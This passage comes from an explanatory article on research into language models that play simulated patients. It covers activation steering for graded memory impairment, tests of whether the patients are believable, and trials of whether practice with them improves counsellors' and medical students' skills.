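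1. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one to play a patient with severe memory problems and one to play a healthy person. It also writes pairs of answers to the same question, one confused and one normal.
2. As with the Assistant Axis, software subtracts the patient model's average activations for the healthy versions from those for the impaired ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction, v, that stands for memory problems.
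3. The software looks for the smallest strength, α, between 1 and 6, at which the problem shows and the text still makes sense.
4. While the patient model writes a reply, the software adds the direction at some tokens and not at others, at random.

The last step can be written as

hₜ′ = hₜ + zₜαv, where zₜ is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise

Here hₜ is the list of activations at token t, and s is the severity, from 0 to 1. In a 50-token reply, a severity of 0.2 changes about 10 tokens and a severity of 0.8 changes about 40. Earlier methods changed every token and varied the strength α, but the results were unstable. Too little strength had no visible effect, and too much produced gibberish.

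The steering method keeps mild, moderate and severe patients in the right order. Human raters who ranked three conversations by severity scored 0.92 on average, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and an LLM judge scored 0.94. For reasoning problems, the human score was 0.93 with steering and 0.50 when a prompt only named the severity. The patient model was Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

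Because the order is right, a designer could calibrate the setting, which is impossible with the eating-disorder scores. The designer would give the steered patient a standard memory test at several settings and pick the one whose result matched a real person's. Zhang and colleagues did not do this. They state that s is only the chance of changing a token and does not translate directly into clinical test scores. A patient at 0.5 seems more impaired than one at 0.3, but neither setting corresponds to a known degree of illness.

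The directions may also contain stereotypes, since they come from examples that a language model wrote. To see what each direction meant, the researchers added it while asking the model to explain an arbitrary symbol. The model answered "blurred out" with the direction for memory. It swore and refused to answer with the direction for poor social understanding, which is a crude picture of such a patient. Raters also mistook memory problems for reasoning problems in 22% of cases. The raters were volunteers from the researchers' group and academic colleagues, so people who work with dementia patients might be harder to satisfy.

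For eating disorders, a designer would need to reduce concern about weight without reducing restraint. Using a separate direction for each might make this possible, but nobody has tried it, and the two are closely linked in the models' picture of the illness.

### When people can't tell the difference

The best evidence that simulated patients can be believable comes from Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot and found that people differ widely in how they communicate and express emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls a patient's medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style. Fifteen people judged whether conversations were real or simulated and were right 55% of the time.

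If half of the conversations were real, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Suppose the graders recognised a share r of the conversations and guessed the rest. Their accuracy would be r + (1 − r)/2, so an accuracy of 0.55 means that r is 0.10, or about one conversation in ten.

This is an impressive result for patients who type their symptoms into a chatbot, but a counselling session is longer and gives a simulated patient more chances to say something odd. The test also measures only believability. A grader who reads one story by a woman who hates her body sees nothing wrong with it. The mistake becomes visible only when somebody compares all five women, who hate their bodies equally, with the real scores.

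*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found this kind of error across a whole group of simulated participants. The researchers gave medical scenarios to real people, who asked an AI assistant for help deciding what to do. They then replaced the people with language models and ran each of 30 combinations of scenario and experimental condition ten times. In 26 of the 30, either all ten simulated participants chose the right course of action or none did. Real people varied more and did worse on average. The simulated results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated participants did 10 percentage points better in one scenario than in another, real ones did only 2 to 3 points better, and the uncertainty was about as large as that difference.

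*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared several models with people who played patients with breathing problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the human performers in what they said, but the models used a wider vocabulary and too few hesitations and fillers such as "um". The researchers used automatic measures and did not check them against the judgement of clinicians or students. The shortage of fillers need not conflict with the 55%, because people rarely type "um" to a chatbot either.

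A patient's manner of speaking affects triage as well as believability. Matos and colleagues had patients with five personas describe their symptoms to four language models, which judged how urgently each patient needed care. Across 1,164 cases that clinicians graded, the patient's communication style significantly altered the outcome. A developer who tests such a system only on articulate, cooperative patients may therefore overestimate how well it will serve other patients.

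Comparing simulated patients with textbook descriptions does not show whether they are accurate. Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026), in *MyMentorLLM*, generated 2,100 therapy sessions in which language models played the patient, the trainee and the supervisor. They warn that "conversational plausibility" should not be confused with "psychological fidelity", meaning that a patient can sound right without thinking and feeling as someone with the disorder would. They checked whether patients with depression, anxiety or borderline personality disorder expressed the emotions expected from the diagnosis, but a stereotyped patient would pass that check easily. They also compared the emotions with those in 212 real counselling sessions, but the real sessions were in English and not sorted by disorder, while the simulated ones were in Italian.

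### Whether better patients make better counsellors

Teachers care about accuracy because they hope that practice with realistic patients will carry over to real ones. In the randomised study of 94 novice counsellors by Louie and colleagues, experienced counsellors had written each patient's description and rules of behaviour, and other counsellors had already rated the patients at least 6 out of 7 as training partners. One patient was a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children again.

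Each novice talked to one patient for 10 minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes and talked to a third for 10 minutes. Half of them also received written feedback from another model during the practice. The table shows how their skills changed between the first conversation and the last, in standard deviations:

| Skill | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −0.52 | +0.23 (not significant) |
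| Reflections and questions | No significant change | +0.32 to +0.39 |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −0.39 | −0.28 (not significant) |

The two groups ended up 0.72 standard deviations apart in empathy. Patients that experts considered excellent did not by themselves make novices more empathetic, and may have made them less so. One of the experts' rules may explain why the patients hardly rewarded empathy: "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance." A person with low self-esteem may well react like that. Real clients might also hide their appreciation for the first ten minutes, in which case an accurate patient would teach novices poorly unless someone explained its reactions to them.

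The study cannot show whether practice with simulated patients is better than no practice, because every participant had some. The final conversation was also with a simulated patient, and the software that counted the skills was moderately accurate. A novice could have learned what works on GPT-4o, the model behind all three patients, rather than what works on people.

A later trial, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026), used a more independent test. It followed 50 British medical students from their first-year exams to their second-year exams. All took the usual communication course. During the last three months, 22 were also asked to complete at least ten 20-minute sessions with SimPatient, a simulator that ran on GPT-4o-mini and was instructed to be "reluctant to volunteer information". Trained examiners then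 scored the students' communication in the ordinary practical exam.

Scores rose by 11.0 points in the group with the simulator and by 6.1 in the group without it. The estimated benefit was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.6 to 22.4, so the simulator might have helped a lot, done nothing or done harm. Students' scores changed so unevenly from one year to the next that a trial would need more than 500 students in each group to detect a benefit of this size reliably. Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret, because the students with the simulator had more practice. The researchers suggest that SimPatient showed too little emotion and was too predictable to teach the harder parts of a consultation, but they did not compare it with a better simulator.

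Wang and colleagues also describe two earlier trials with medical students. In one, by Wang, Fan and colleagues, 56 students practised with patients played by GPT or through conventional role play. The GPT group scored 86.8 in the exam, and the role-play group scored 73.6. In the other, Tyrrell and colleagues assigned 378 students to simulated patients or human actors. Both groups felt that their skills had improved, but the simulated patients did slightly worse than the actors. This second trial comes closest to comparing a less realistic patient with a more realistic one, but actors also have faces and voices, and students' opinions of their own skills are a weak measure of what they can do.

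Much of the other research cannot answer the question. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still judge many virtual patients mainly by usability, satisfaction and perceived realism, and seldom by what learners can do afterwards. Their own study had no human learners. When they added feedback to the prompt of a model that played a novice, its motivational interviewing score rose from 1.18 to 1.44 on a scale of 1 to 5. This shows that a model's behaviour changes with its instructions, which is a different process from a student learning a skill.

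None of these trials varied how accurate the patients were. A teacher could do this by randomly assigning trainees to two versions of the same eating-disorder patients, one with the exaggerated body image and one corrected to match the real women's scores. Both groups would get the same practice time and feedback, then interview people who had recovered from a moderate illness and could describe it from memory. Trainees who had met only extreme cases might overlook the moderate ones. They might also do just as well, since exaggerated symptoms are easier for a beginner to recognise, and teachers in many subjects start with obvious examples.
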